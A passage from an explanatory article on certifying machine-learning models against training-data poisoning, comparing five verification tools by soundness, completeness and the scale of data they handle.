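A fixed order also restricts the attacker to replacing clean examples with corrupted ones in the same batch. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who inserts an email and so pushes later ones into different batches. A learner could avoid this limitation by assigning examples to batches based on their content, as partition voting does with its parts, but batch sizes would then vary.

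Both methods' guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the seed, the order and everything else about training, so the fixed seed doesn't need to be secret.

### Comparing the tools

The next table compares the five programs. A complete program recognises every robust case, at least if it has unlimited time and memory.

| Program | Learner | Sound | Complete | Largest training set mentioned here | What it can establish |
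|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | Decision trees | Yes | No | 13,007 | One prediction can't change |
| Li and colleagues | Nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes, given enough time | 60,000 | One prediction can or can't change |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Models trained by gradient descent | Yes, for one seed | No | 60,000 | Ranges for all parameters, and so for any prediction |
| RobustRange | Any linear rule that fits all the labels | Yes, for its own definition | No | 80,136 | Bounds on the flips needed to change one prediction |
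| Exact method | Linear models trained by gradient descent | Yes, for one seed | Yes, given enough time | 320 | The worst test error or training loss from any one attack |

Completeness is computationally feasible for nearest neighbours because, once K is chosen, the label depends on only a few nearby examples. With gradient descent, every example can affect every parameter, and the exact method has so far worked only on a few hundred examples.

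Unlike most of the others, the exact method also finds the most errors that a single attack can cause across a test set. Antidote and the nearest-neighbour program consider a separate attack on each input. Suppose an attacker could change any one of ten predictions but never more than two at once. Separate certificates would guarantee none of the ten, but the exact method could guarantee that at least eight stay the same.

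The five programs measure the robustness of an already chosen learner but don't improve it. The results can be disappointing, as when a budget of 190 examples could change the labels of 94% of letters. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their analysis with partition voting, which would enlarge the vote's certificates wherever the analysis proved that changing a single voter takes several bad examples. But each voter trains on a small part of the data, and the calculated ranges are widest when the training set is small.
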